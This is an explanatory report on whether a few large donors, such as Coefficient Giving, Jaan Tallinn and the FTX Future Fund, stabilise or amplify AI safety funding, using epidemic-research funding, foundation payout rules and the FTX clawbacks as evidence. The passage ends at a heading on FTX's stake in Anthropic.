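# Do Large Philanthropic Funders Steady or Sharpen Funding Cycles in AI Safety?

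## What a funding cycle is, and who pays for work on neglected risks

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Governments, universities and AI companies pay for some of it. A few very rich people pay for much of the rest, and one organisation, Coefficient Giving, gives several times as much as any other donor. A funding cycle is the rise and fall of money for a field. Funding usually rises when something alarming happens or donors get richer, and falls when attention or donors' money moves elsewhere. Laboratories that train people in a good year cannot keep them through a bad one without funding, so it matters whether a few large donors reduce these swings or make them larger.

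AI safety is too young to have gone through many cycles. Epidemic research has gone through several, and people have counted the money.

### Panic and neglect

Health experts use the term "panic-and-neglect cycle" for funding that rises after a shock and falls when attention moves on. The phrase appears in the title of *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), a report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank and the Wellcome Trust supported. *Breaking the "cycle of panic and neglect"* (Hemm and Johnson, 2021) describes how governments rush out emergency money and promise permanent structures against the next outbreak. Once the threat has passed, the commitments lapse and nobody maintains what the emergency money built.

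Research on SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, went through the whole sequence. The disease appeared in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases increased its funding for research on it from at most $5 million a year to $51 million in 2003, according to STAT News figures cited by Quartz. Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication* (2020) reports that the institute's parent body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 28 coronavirus grants in 2002 and 103 in 2008, after which the number fell sharply. Researchers entered the field as funding rose and left as it fell. "They rush in and they rush out," the virologist Susan Weiss told Undark. Brenda Hogue of Arizona State University had begun work on a vaccine, but she and her colleagues turned to other things when the funding dropped.

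*The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* (Head, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers infectious-disease research awards from public and philanthropic funders between 2000 and 2017. Coronavirus research received about $490 million over those 18 years, including $149.5 million in 2004. Undark's count of grants peaks four years later, probably because a grant runs for years after the award. A smaller peak of $87.7 million came in 2015, after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. By August 2020, the same research group had tracked $1.6 billion for Covid-19, more than three times the 2000–2017 total for all coronaviruses.

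The decline after Covid-19 is now under way, at least in the United States. The White House opened an office for pandemic preparedness in 2023, and the Trump administration has left it vacant, according to The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has lost about a quarter of its staff, by its union's count. A White House spokesman disputes that any of this has weakened the country's defences.

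Funding ought to rise when people are dying of a new disease. The damage comes from the fall that follows, and from surges that end before a vaccine programme or a trained group can be built.

### Why so few pay between shocks

Fan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, give two economic reasons for the neglect. Preventing a pandemic is a global public good. People everywhere benefit whether or not they paid, so each country has a reason to let others pay. People and governments also prefer benefits now to benefits later, and prevention costs money now. Fan and colleagues estimate that donors spent $91.6 billion on health support for Covid-19 in 2020–23, most of it on the response, and that investment in preparedness is around $10 billion a year.

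Governments also have a political reason to neglect prevention. As the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness put it, "the mark of success is that nothing happens", and a minister can hardly campaign on having prevented an epidemic. More information does not seem to solve this problem. Hemm and Johnson counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions between 2009 and 2021, which produced 16 reports on how to prepare better, yet most countries were still unprepared for Covid-19.

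So in years when a risk gets little attention, the work depends on funders who don't need to please voters or customers. Philanthropists can fund something that will probably never be needed, and can keep funding it after press coverage fades. But few people have enough money to do this, and fewer still can be persuaded to spend it on an unlikely disaster. Advanced AI is similar in most respects, except that companies have a commercial reason to make their products behave well. That leaves donors with the work that no company would gain from doing alone.

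Fields that rely on government money can also depend on a few funders. The NIH, a government body, provided 77% of the coronavirus funding that Head and colleagues identified.

### The funders

The two large private funders of epidemic work are the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. The Gates Foundation provided $9.2 billion, or 8.8%, of the $104.9 billion that Head and colleagues counted across all infectious diseases. Wellcome is a London charity funded by the fortune that the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome left in 1936. Head and colleagues contrast Wellcome's curiosity-driven grants with the Gates Foundation's more focused, data-driven strategies.

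The main funders of AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, chooses their grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away in its yearly rounds. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for less than a year before the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

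These funders differ in where the money sits and who can withhold it, and on that basis they fall into three kinds.

- An endowed foundation owns a stock of investments and spends part of it each year. The share it spends is its payout rate. Wellcome is the clear case: no living person has to decide each year whether to give it more, so its budget follows its investments and its own spending rules.
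- A living donor keeps the fortune, often largely in the shares of one or two companies, and releases money as he or she sees fit. Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all belong here. A living donor can double a budget in a year for which an endowed foundation would need a decade, and can also stop.
- A pooled fund collects from many contributors and spends what they have pledged. It raises money in rounds called replenishments, each covering several years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which develops vaccines with money from governments and foundations, works in this way.

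A funder's name can mislead readers about where its money comes from. Good Ventures is legally a foundation, but its budget depends on two living donors who can change their minds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sounds like a pooled fund, but most of its money comes from one man. The Gates Foundation has a large endowment, and its founder still adds to it.

### Steadier than what?

A *stabilizer* is a funder whose presence makes a field's total funding swing less than it would have without that funder, and an *amplifier* is one whose presence makes it swing more. Both definitions compare the actual field with one that nobody can observe, in which the funder never gave anything. A donor whose grants vary widely could still be a stabilizer if those grants rise in the years when governments cut funding, so looking at the funder's own budget is not enough.

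The comparison is hard to make because everybody else behaves differently when the funder is present. In East Africa, for example, the United States was for years a major funder of disease surveillance and laboratories, until it cut back from 2025. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a form of Ebola with no licensed vaccine, and by 24 June it had 1,000 confirmed cases. Mugisha, Niyibizi and colleagues (2026), in *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, observe that political interest in paying for preparedness from national budgets rises at the height of each outbreak and then declines. They call this a rational short-term response for governments with tight budgets, competing priorities and outside money on offer.

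While the United States paid, it kept open laboratories that might otherwise have closed between outbreaks. But its money was also one of the reasons governments did not build up their own funding, and its withdrawal was itself a shock. Whether the United States was a stabilizer depends on what those governments would have spent without the American money, and there is no record of that. Economists call it crowding out when one funder's money replaces another's, and crowding in when it attracts the other's money. If a steady donor crowds out everyone else, total funding stays steady only as long as that donor stays.

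A large donor's effect is also hard to judge in AI safety when that donor has largely built the field. Without the donor, the field might have been a few part-time researchers on erratic small grants. Almost any large donor then seems to increase swings in dollars, because there was hardly any money to fluctuate before, but the same donor may seem to reduce swings as a fraction of average total funding. The formula below uses the fraction because a 40% cut hurts a small field as much as a large one, which makes the fraction the better measure for organisations that have to meet a payroll.

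### The arithmetic of a few funders

Suppose funder *i* supplies on average a share $s_i$ of a field's money, and the standard deviation of its yearly budget is a fraction $c_i$ of the mean. In a typical year, a budget that averages $100 million with *c* = 40% will be between $60 million and $140 million. Let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between the budgets of funders *i* and *j*. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they vary independently, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. A budget's correlation with itself is 1.

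The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all pairs. Dividing by the square of the field's average total turns the dollars into shares:

$$V^2 = \sum_i \sum_j s_i \, s_j \, c_i \, c_j \, r_{ij}$$

*V* is then the fraction by which the field's total varies.

Two special cases do most of the work. If all funders have the same *c* and their budgets are unrelated, only the pairs that match a funder with itself survive, and

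$$V = c\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The sum of squared shares is a standard measure of how concentrated the money is among the largest funders. It equals 1 when there is a single funder and falls towards 0 as the money spreads out. If instead all the budgets move in perfect step, every $r_{ij}$ is 1 and, because the shares add up to 1, *V* equals *c*.

If *c* = 40%, the total varies by 40% with one funder. With four equal funders whose budgets are independent, the sum of squared shares is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, its square root is 1/2, and the total varies by 20%. If the four budgets move together, the total varies by 40%, so the three extra funders don't make it any steadier. If each pair of budgets has a correlation of 0.5, the total varies by 32%, and no number of equal funders at that correlation could bring it below 28%.

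The yearly totals in Head and colleagues allow a rough check of whether 40% is realistic. Funding for all infectious-disease research varied by about 20% of its mean between 2000 and 2017. Funding for coronavirus research varied by at least 120% of its mean, even assuming it was constant outside the two peak years. Funding varies more in narrow fields than in broad ones, and AI safety is a narrow field.

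The coronavirus figures also show how little smaller funders can do to steady total funding. The NIH provided 77% of the money, so the sum of squared shares was at least 0.6. If the other funders' spending had varied as much as the NIH's, but independently of it, they would have reduced the swing in the total by only about a fifth. Their spending was surely not independent, since the same outbreaks alarmed all of them.

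Concentration does not by itself make funding unstable. Imagine a field in which one donor supplies 90% of the money and varies by only 5%, while an unrelated group of others supplies the remaining 10% and varies by 40%. The field's total varies by 6%, far less than with the four independent funders above. A field with a dominant donor is roughly as steady or erratic as that donor. However, the formula describes ordinary variation and is a poor guide to a single collapse, because *c* comes from past years, and twenty calm years are almost no help in predicting the year in which the donor goes bankrupt or loses interest.

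In AI safety, the term to worry about may be *r*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that much of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, though he gives no portfolio figures. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) ties the next wave of money to the stock-market listings of two companies. If that is right, several donors who look separate on a list of funders may behave much like one donor in a bad year. Such donors would have high shared exposure, which is the degree to which several funders' wealth rises and falls with the same assets.

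Anyone can look up the shares, more or less. The variation, the correlation and the missing comparison take more work, and they lead to these questions, in this order:

- How much of a rise or fall in a foundation's wealth reaches its grants, and how quickly?
- What happens to a field when a donor's fortune vanishes within days, as Bankman-Fried's did?
- Has Open Philanthropy, with most of the money in AI safety, held the field's total steady or moved it?
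- What changes when a main funder still has the money and leaves by choice?
- Does private money for epidemic preparedness bring governments in, or let them step back?
- How closely does AI safety's money follow the share prices of AI companies?
- What do the swings cost the organisations that live on grants, and which arrangements reduce them?
- Under what conditions, in the end, does a field with a few large donors come out steadier than it would have been without them?

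## How foundations turn changes in wealth into changes in grants

US law requires private foundations that mainly make grants to spend about 5% of the average value of their investments each year on grants and other charitable purposes (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, *Investing with Purpose*, 2023). Congress set the first minimum, 6%, in 1969 and lowered it to 5% in 1981. A foundation that spends more than the minimum in one year can count the excess towards later years. The minimum does not apply to universities, which also rely partly on endowments, or to foreign charities such as Wellcome.

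Foundations can pay out more than 5%, but the evidence on how many do is mixed. *Foundation giving is up* (Sato, 2026) reports a survey by Candid, which collects data on American foundations. Of the 288 independent foundations that gave a payout rate for 2025, about half paid out between 5% and 5.4%, and the median has been 5% for five years. Only 8% of the foundations that Candid approached replied. The Johnson Center's *An Evaluation* (2021) found that about half of US foundations paid out 6% or more in 2018, and nearly a quarter paid out 15% or more in each year from 2013. The difference is probably due to small foundations, many of which receive money from a family each year and then give it all away. Among 979 large endowed foundations, payout rates fell as endowments grew, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

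Many foundations normally pay out only the legal minimum. If a foundation always pays out 5% of its current assets, its grants rise and fall in proportion to those assets. For example, if its investments lose a third of their value, its grants also fall by a third.

### The smoothing rule

Some foundations soften this by averaging. Under the usual smoothing rule, a year's grants *G* are the payout rate *p* times the average of the last three year-end asset values *A*:

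$$G_t = p \times \frac{A_{t-1} + A_{t-2} + A_{t-3}}{3}$$

Suppose a foundation has had assets of 100 for years and pays out 5% a year. Its assets then fall to 50 and stay there. If it bases grants on current assets, they drop from 5 to 2.5 immediately. If it uses a three-year average of assets, the first average is (50 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 83.3, so grants fall to 4.17, then 3.33, and reach 2.5 in the third year. The table also shows a fall that lasts only one year, and a doubling of assets that either lasts or reverses after a year. It assumes that investment returns otherwise just cover the grants.

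| Assets | Rule | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to 50 and stay | No smoothing | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | Smoothing | 5 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fall to 50 for one year | No smoothing | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Smoothing | 5 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 5 |
| Rise to 200 and stay | No smoothing | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Smoothing | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 | 10 |
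| Rise to 200 for one year | No smoothing | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Smoothing | 5 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 5 |

When the fall lasts one year, grantees lose 2.5 in total under either rule, but smoothing spreads the loss thinly enough that most could probably absorb it. When the fall is permanent, smoothing only gives them two more years to adjust, and the extra 2.5 the foundation pays out in that time comes from an endowment that has already halved. More generally, if each year's percentage change in assets is unrelated to the last, a three-year average reduces the typical yearly change in grants to about 58% of what it would otherwise be (one divided by the square root of three). Over ten or twenty years, grants still follow assets.

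In the first year of the boom rows, after assets double to 200, smoothed grants of 6.67 are only 3.3% of assets, which is below the legal minimum for an American foundation. The foundation can cover the gap with excess spending from earlier years, if it has any, or pay the money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which it can recommend grants later. Otherwise it has to spend more. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that private foundations gave nearly $3 billion to such funds between 2010 and 2020, and that the proportion given this way was higher when a foundation's returns were higher, which they take as some evidence of smoothing. The law lets a foundation soften a fall in assets as much as it likes but pushes it to pass on a rise quickly, and grantees who expand on that money risk cuts if the boom ends.

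Most foundations don't base their spending on a multi-year average. Only 28% of the foundations that answered the survey in Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* use a multi-year period to set their spending. Candid's *Foundations and the Great Recession* puts the share at between a quarter and a third in surveys from 2003 and 2009, and many of the largest foundations were among those that averaged. Community foundations, which raise money from local donors, were much more likely to average (56%) than independent ones (17%). Averaging is more common still at universities, where about three-quarters of endowments claim to follow a smoothing rule.

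### What happened to grants after 2008

The financial crisis is the best-documented case of a sudden loss. US foundations lost 17.2% of their assets in 2008, according to Lawrence and Mukai's *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (2010). Estimates of how far their grants fell in 2009 differ. Candid says giving fell by 2% and then held steady in 2010. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Under Pressure* (2020) says assets fell by 21% and giving by around half as much, which would be about 10%.

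The Chronicle doesn't give a source for its figure, but it is close to the first estimates. Lawrence and Mukai of the Foundation Center, which later merged with another organisation to form Candid, estimated in 2010 that giving had dropped by 8.4% to $42.9 billion in 2009. Giving USA, a yearly report on American donations, put the drop at 8.6%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving Fell 3.2% Last Year, Report Finds*. The Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) then put giving in 2010 at $45.7 billion, virtually unchanged from 2009 and 2.1% below the 2008 record. Foundations had evidently given nearly $3 billion more in 2009 than first estimated. Candid's 2% is the revised figure, and the better one for the total.

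But inflation-adjusted domestic grants from the largest American foundations fell further. *The Power and Precedent of Countercyclical Grantmaking*, republished by the National Center for Family Philanthropy, reports that these grants, from about 1,000 foundations, were 5% below their 2007 level in 2008 and 14% below it in 2009, and did not fully recover until 2014. The figures come from the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which campaigns for foundations to give more. American charities that relied on these foundations fared much worse than the 2% fall in the total suggests.

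Smoothing partly explains why grants fell less than assets. Foundations that averaged their assets over several years were still counting the good years before 2008. Others chose to draw on their endowments to support their grants. Nearly two in five of the foundations surveyed in late 2009 were doing so. Independent foundations' giving in 2009 equaled 6.8% of their assets at the end of 2008, the highest share the Foundation Center had recorded. The Rockefeller Foundation lost $1.2 billion and ended 2008 with $2.9 billion, but it raised its payout rate and cut its funding by only 5.5%.

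The Gates Foundation lost about 20% of its assets in 2008 and then increased its spending from $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, about 7% of what it had left. On Lawrence and Mukai's early figures, which count only its grants, giving by all other foundations fell by 9.4%, and the Gates Foundation's increase reduced the overall fall to 8.4%. The foundation therefore steadied total giving that year, although it provided only about 7% of the money. In a field where one funder supplies half the money, the same proportional increase would cancel out an equal proportional cut by everyone else.

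However, an Urban Institute study found that most foundations with more than $1 million in assets made little or no change to their payout rates during the downturn, as reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Maker Dilemma* (2020). Total giving could still fall by only 2% because a few very large foundations provide many of the dollars. Grants in a field whose funders are all of ordinary size should therefore follow the market more closely than the national figures did.

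### Whether boards keep to their own rules

A smoothing rule only steadies grants if the people in charge follow it in a bad year. The closest evidence comes from universities, whose leaders have more freedom than foundation leaders because no law requires them to pay out anything. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) covers about 200 American universities that award doctorates, from the late 1980s to 2009. It compares universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, whose endowments had gained or lost different amounts.

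Under a smoothing rule, this year's returns should not affect this year's payout, because the formula uses only past values. Payouts roughly followed this pattern after gains but fell immediately after losses. Brown and colleagues knew the exact formula for 69 endowments, so they could calculate what each should have paid. A loss equal to 10% of a university's yearly budget took the payout rate about half a percentage point below the formula, roughly a tenth of a normal payout. They found that legal limits on spending from gifts that had lost value explained almost none of this. The effect came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. Brown and colleagues call this endowment hoarding and suspect that presidents don't want to leave behind less than they inherited. Only about one observation in eight falls in that group,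 so the explanation rests on fewer cases than the finding itself. A loss equal to 10% of the yearly budget also led to 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track staff in that year and another 6.1% fewer in the next.

Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, disagree with Brown and colleagues. They point out that Brown and colleagues count any positive return as a positive shock, including expected ones. Three-quarters of the observations are therefore "positive", many of them trivial, while the negative ones come almost entirely from the crashes of 2001–02 and 2008–09. Comparing mild gains with severe losses is likely to make only the losses seem to matter. Rosen and Sappington instead forecast each endowment's value from the two previous years and treated the difference between forecast and outcome as the shock. Across more than 700 universities, an unexpected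 10% rise or fall in an endowment's value moved the next year's payout by about 13% in the same direction.

Their objection weakens the claim that universities treat gains and losses differently. It matters less for the finding that endowments paid out less than their own formulas required after heavy losses, which doesn't depend on how gains are classified. A 13% response is also much larger than smoothing would produce, since a three-year average would pass on only about a third of a 10% change in the first year. Taken at face value, Rosen and Sappington's results show that universities treated gains and losses alike but didn't smooth their spending. Neither study covers foundations, which can't cut as deeply because of the legal minimum. Still, a published smoothing rule seems weak evidence of what a board will do after a crash.

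### Should a foundation spend more in a downturn?

Some people in philanthropy think that smoothing is too cautious and that foundations should increase their grants when markets fall. They argue that charities lose other income at the same time, that an organisation that closes in a recession may not reopen, and that endowments grow back. The California Endowment gave 23% more in 2009 than in 2007, and the Lumina Foundation, which works on access to higher education, gave 98% more. The rest of the 100 largest foundations gave 11% less. Lumina's chief executive, Jamie Merisotis, said that its partners were too important to its long-term goal to let them shrink. When Covid-19 arrived, some campaigners asked Congress to make foundations double their payout for at least three years.

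Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, answered them in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Hewlett's founders meant it to last indefinitely, and Kramer's main point is that a foundation that spends its endowment down from $10 billion to $8 billion may get back to $10 billion in a few years, but by then it would otherwise have had perhaps $12 billion. Hewlett cut its grant budget after 2008 and still needed ten years to regain its 2007 value. The Packard Foundation, once larger than Hewlett, handled the crash of the early 2000s differently and ended up about 20% smaller, where it has remained. Kramer also mentions an unnamed foundation that overspent after 2008 and now has a grant budget more than a third smaller than it would have been. Borrowing doesn't avoid the problem. By his figures, a $10 billion foundation that sells $1 billion of 30-year bonds to pay for grants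 ends up with about $2 billion less than it would otherwise have had.

Kramer also argues that the current board gets the thanks for extra grants, while future grantees, who don't yet know they are affected, bear the cost. Payout rules exist to restrain the resulting temptation to overspend. He would still overspend for a specific and unusual need, or if doing so brought in new funders on a large scale.

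How quickly an endowment recovers depends a lot on the period. Kramer cites average returns of 5.8% a year for 27 of the largest foundations since 2008, which is too little to cover a 5% payout and inflation. Binfarè and Zimmerschied find 5.0% a year for 2008–2016, but 11.4% for 1991–2007. A foundation that overspent during the 1990s would have recovered easily. Nobody can know during a crash what returns will follow, so the case for spending more has to depend on what the money would achieve now. The two foundations that did spend more shrank, though their leaders expressed no regret. After inflation, the California Endowment's assets fell from $5.7 billion in 2007 to $3.8 billion in 2017, and Lumina's fell from $1.7 billion to $1.3 billion.

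Hewlett's plan tries to protect existing grantees without overspending. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Spending, flexibility, and dealing with economic downturns*, about 60% of its grant budget goes automatically to its permanent programmes, and the rest pays for time-limited projects and new opportunities. In a year when investments lose money, the budget stays the same. The next year, Hewlett abandons its smoothing rule and spends 5.1% of the new, lower value. If assets fall from 100 to 80, smoothing would give a budget of 4.67, while Hewlett's plan gives 4.08. The total falls faster than under smoothing, but the permanent programmes still get 3, and the whole cut comes from the flexible part, which falls from 2 to 1.08. Hewlett estimates that it could lose about 20% in one year without more than modest cuts to continuing work.

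Hewlett has in effect announced in advance that it will depart from smoothing, which Brown and colleagues found universities doing without notice. This works well for organisations that Hewlett already supports but poorly for a new field, because new work depends on the flexible money. In a young field such as AI safety, where many organisations are looking for their first large grant, a funder with this policy could keep funding steady for its existing grantees and still amplify the swings for everyone else.

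Both sides of this dispute focus on market crashes, but funding for neglected risks can also suffer when markets do well and governments cut their support, as happened recently in the United States. In early 2025, after the federal government cut its funding, the MacArthur Foundation promised a payout rate of at least 6% for two years and urged others to do the same. In Sato's survey, 27% of independent foundations reported a higher payout rate for 2025, and about two-thirds of all respondents gave more dollars. Yet the combined total for the 466 foundations that reported both years was flat at $19.4 billion, presumably because some large funders gave less.

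### Donors who keep the fortune

None of these rules binds a living donor who gives from personal wealth. The 5% minimum applies only to money that a foundation already holds, and a donor who keeps the fortune has no board responsible for grantees decades from now. Private foundations must also file public tax returns listing their assets and spending, so anyone can calculate their payout rates, but there is no such record for a private fortune.

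Donors' freedom to choose when and how much to give can also steady grants. In 2009, while endowed foundations were protecting what they had left, Stanley and Fiona Druckenmiller put $705 million into their foundation, and Lawrence and Mukai list gifts like this among the reasons giving didn't fall further. Unlike Hewlett, a donor who gives away a small part of a fortune each year can ignore a crash entirely. A donor who moves several years' worth of grants into a foundation while share prices are high can protect grantees from a later fall better than any three-year average would.

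But all of this depends on the donor choosing to do it and on the fortune surviving, and a fortune held mostly in one company is less certain to survive. If a donor's wealth falls from 100 to 50, the donor can keep giving 5 for years or stop that week, and grantees have no formula for predicting which.

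## When a donor's fortune collapses: the FTX Future Fund in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and lost it, along with his fortune, within days in November 2022. Prosecutors accused him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. For nine months before the collapse, a small team gave away some of his money through the FTX Future Fund, and AI safety was one of its main interests. A smoothing rule can't help grantees when the donor has no assets left to pay from. The outcome for the Future Fund's grantees depended on bankruptcy law and on whether another donor stepped in.

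### Nine months of grants

The fund opened on 28 February 2022 with the aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects. Its team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). The fund covered AI, pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it with the philosopher William MacAskill and three others.

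The team wanted to learn how to give money away quickly. It gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of their own, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also held an open call, which lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. Staff chose the remaining grants themselves. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported the results of the first four months, rounded to the nearest million:

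| Who chose | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. The largest AI grant the team described was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of a language model. Lionel Levine's group at Cornell received $1.5 million for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A summer course in machine-learning safety received up to $490,000. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety.

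Published totals for the fund differ because they cover different things. The $132 million is everything the team had awarded by the end of June, including investments in companies, whether or not the money had been paid out. The team expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, which would bring the total to $157 million and probably explains most of the roughly $160 million in commitments reported after the collapse. EA Forum's *Future Fund* gives around $100 million, less than the team had awarded by June. That figure may be an estimate of what the fund paid out, or a repeat of its launch target. The $190 million in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is for all of FTX's philanthropy. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives $30 million for AI safety alone, but this is money earmarked, a looser category than money awarded.

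On Thursday 10 November, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues resigned together from the Future Fund in an open letter. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes their doubts about "the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for the grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some accounts also date the resignation to the 11th, but that morning Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that it had happened on Thursday.

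### Promised grants and expected grants

Some grantees lost promised money. In their letter the team said that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. Nobody outside knew how many, and Service (2022), in *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, reported that it was unclear how much of the $132 million had been paid out. HelixNano had been awarded $10 million for work on a vaccine, and Sherlock Biosciences $2 million for infectious disease tests. ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's news service, relayed a Reuters report that researchers at leading universities lacked money they had counted on, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to.

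Organisations also lost grants that nobody had promised but that they had reason to expect, and these losses are harder to measure than broken promises. By mid-June the regrantors had used $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, so they still had roughly $70 million to give to projects. The Future Fund team was also giving money to other grantmakers to distribute, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants. The collapse could therefore affect people who had never applied to the fund.

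Expectations like these affect what organisations build. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk. It also bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and visiting researchers. The fund never paid for Lighthaven directly, but Habryka (2024), who heads Lightcone, recalls in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively. Lightcone spent about $8 million a year before the collapse and about $3 million a year afterwards. Other funders accounted for some of that fall, but Lightcone still had the hotel and its mortgage.

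Grantees who read the June update closely had some warning. The team described the regranting programme as a six-month trial that it would review in the autumn, and it had no plans for another open call soon. A cautious organisation would not have hired permanent staff on the basis of a trial. However, the team was also talking about giving up to $1 billion in a year, and organisations that cautious would have been slow to apply.

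### Money that had to go back

Grantees that had received their money in full were also at risk. When a company goes bankrupt, a bankruptcy estate collects the company's assets and distributes them among its creditors. Under US law, the estate can also demand the return of some of the money the company paid out before it failed. Such a demand is called a clawback, and two time periods limit it.

- For the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, the estate can recover payments that settled an existing debt. The reasoning is that one creditor should not get ahead of the others because the company paid it last.
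- For the two years before the filing, the estate can recover payments that the company made in order to cheat its creditors. It can also recover payments for which an insolvent company got less than fair value in return.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so the 90-day period began on 13 August 2022 and the two-year period on 11 November 2020. All of the Future Fund's grants fell within the two-year period because the fund opened in February 2022.

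The two-year rule was the main risk for grantees. A gift does not usually settle a debt, and the giver gets nothing of value in return, so the test is easy to meet if FTX was insolvent at the time. A recipient that acted in good faith is protected only up to the value of what it gave in exchange. In 1998 Congress protected many ordinary donations to charity, but only those made by individuals, and Bankman-Fried's money came through companies. A grantee could still owe the full amount even if it had spent every dollar on the research it had promised to do.

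The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, was in a relatively easy position. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that it had received $1.25 million, had not spent most of it and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, set it aside, and by 2024 had returned it to the estate, less legal and administrative costs. It noted that the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. The fund had made the most difference to these grantees, and clawbacks threatened them most.

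Lightcone, one of them, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. According to the estate's complaint, the transfers came on six dates between March and October 2022, the last three within the 90-day period. Lightcone offered a settlement worth a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate rejected it without a counter-offer and sued. They later settled for $1.7 million, around half of what Lightcone had received by Habryka's reckoning. Legal fees took another 15%, which left Lightcone with roughly 35% of the money for work it had already done. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the defence.

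Lightcone could not pay the $1.7 million itself, so Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund advanced the money. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what that fund recommends for Lightcone in future, until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million. FTX's bankruptcy thus reduced what a grantee would receive years later from a different, solvent donor.

Other grantees settled on different terms. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the US and UK that house several effective altruism projects, paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022 (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, announced its settlement under the title *BERI returns all FTX funds*. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had received $6.5 million, more than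 ARC and Lightcone together. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reported during Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023 that FTX's new managers were looking at whether they could recover it. It is unclear whether they recovered any.

Most recipients of small grants probably never heard from the estate's lawyers, some of whom charged around $2,000 an hour, so that five hours' work cost as much as a $10,000 grant. The estate also had a deadline for filing lawsuits, separate from the periods above. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that it passed in November 2024, and that grantees not sued by then should be safe unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A researcher with a few thousand dollars of FTX money might therefore have wondered for two years whether to spend it. One recipient of a small grant waited until the deadline had passed and then gave the whole amount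 to charities that help the very poor. Another, in New Zealand, was still waiting for a six-year limit under that country's law to run out.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

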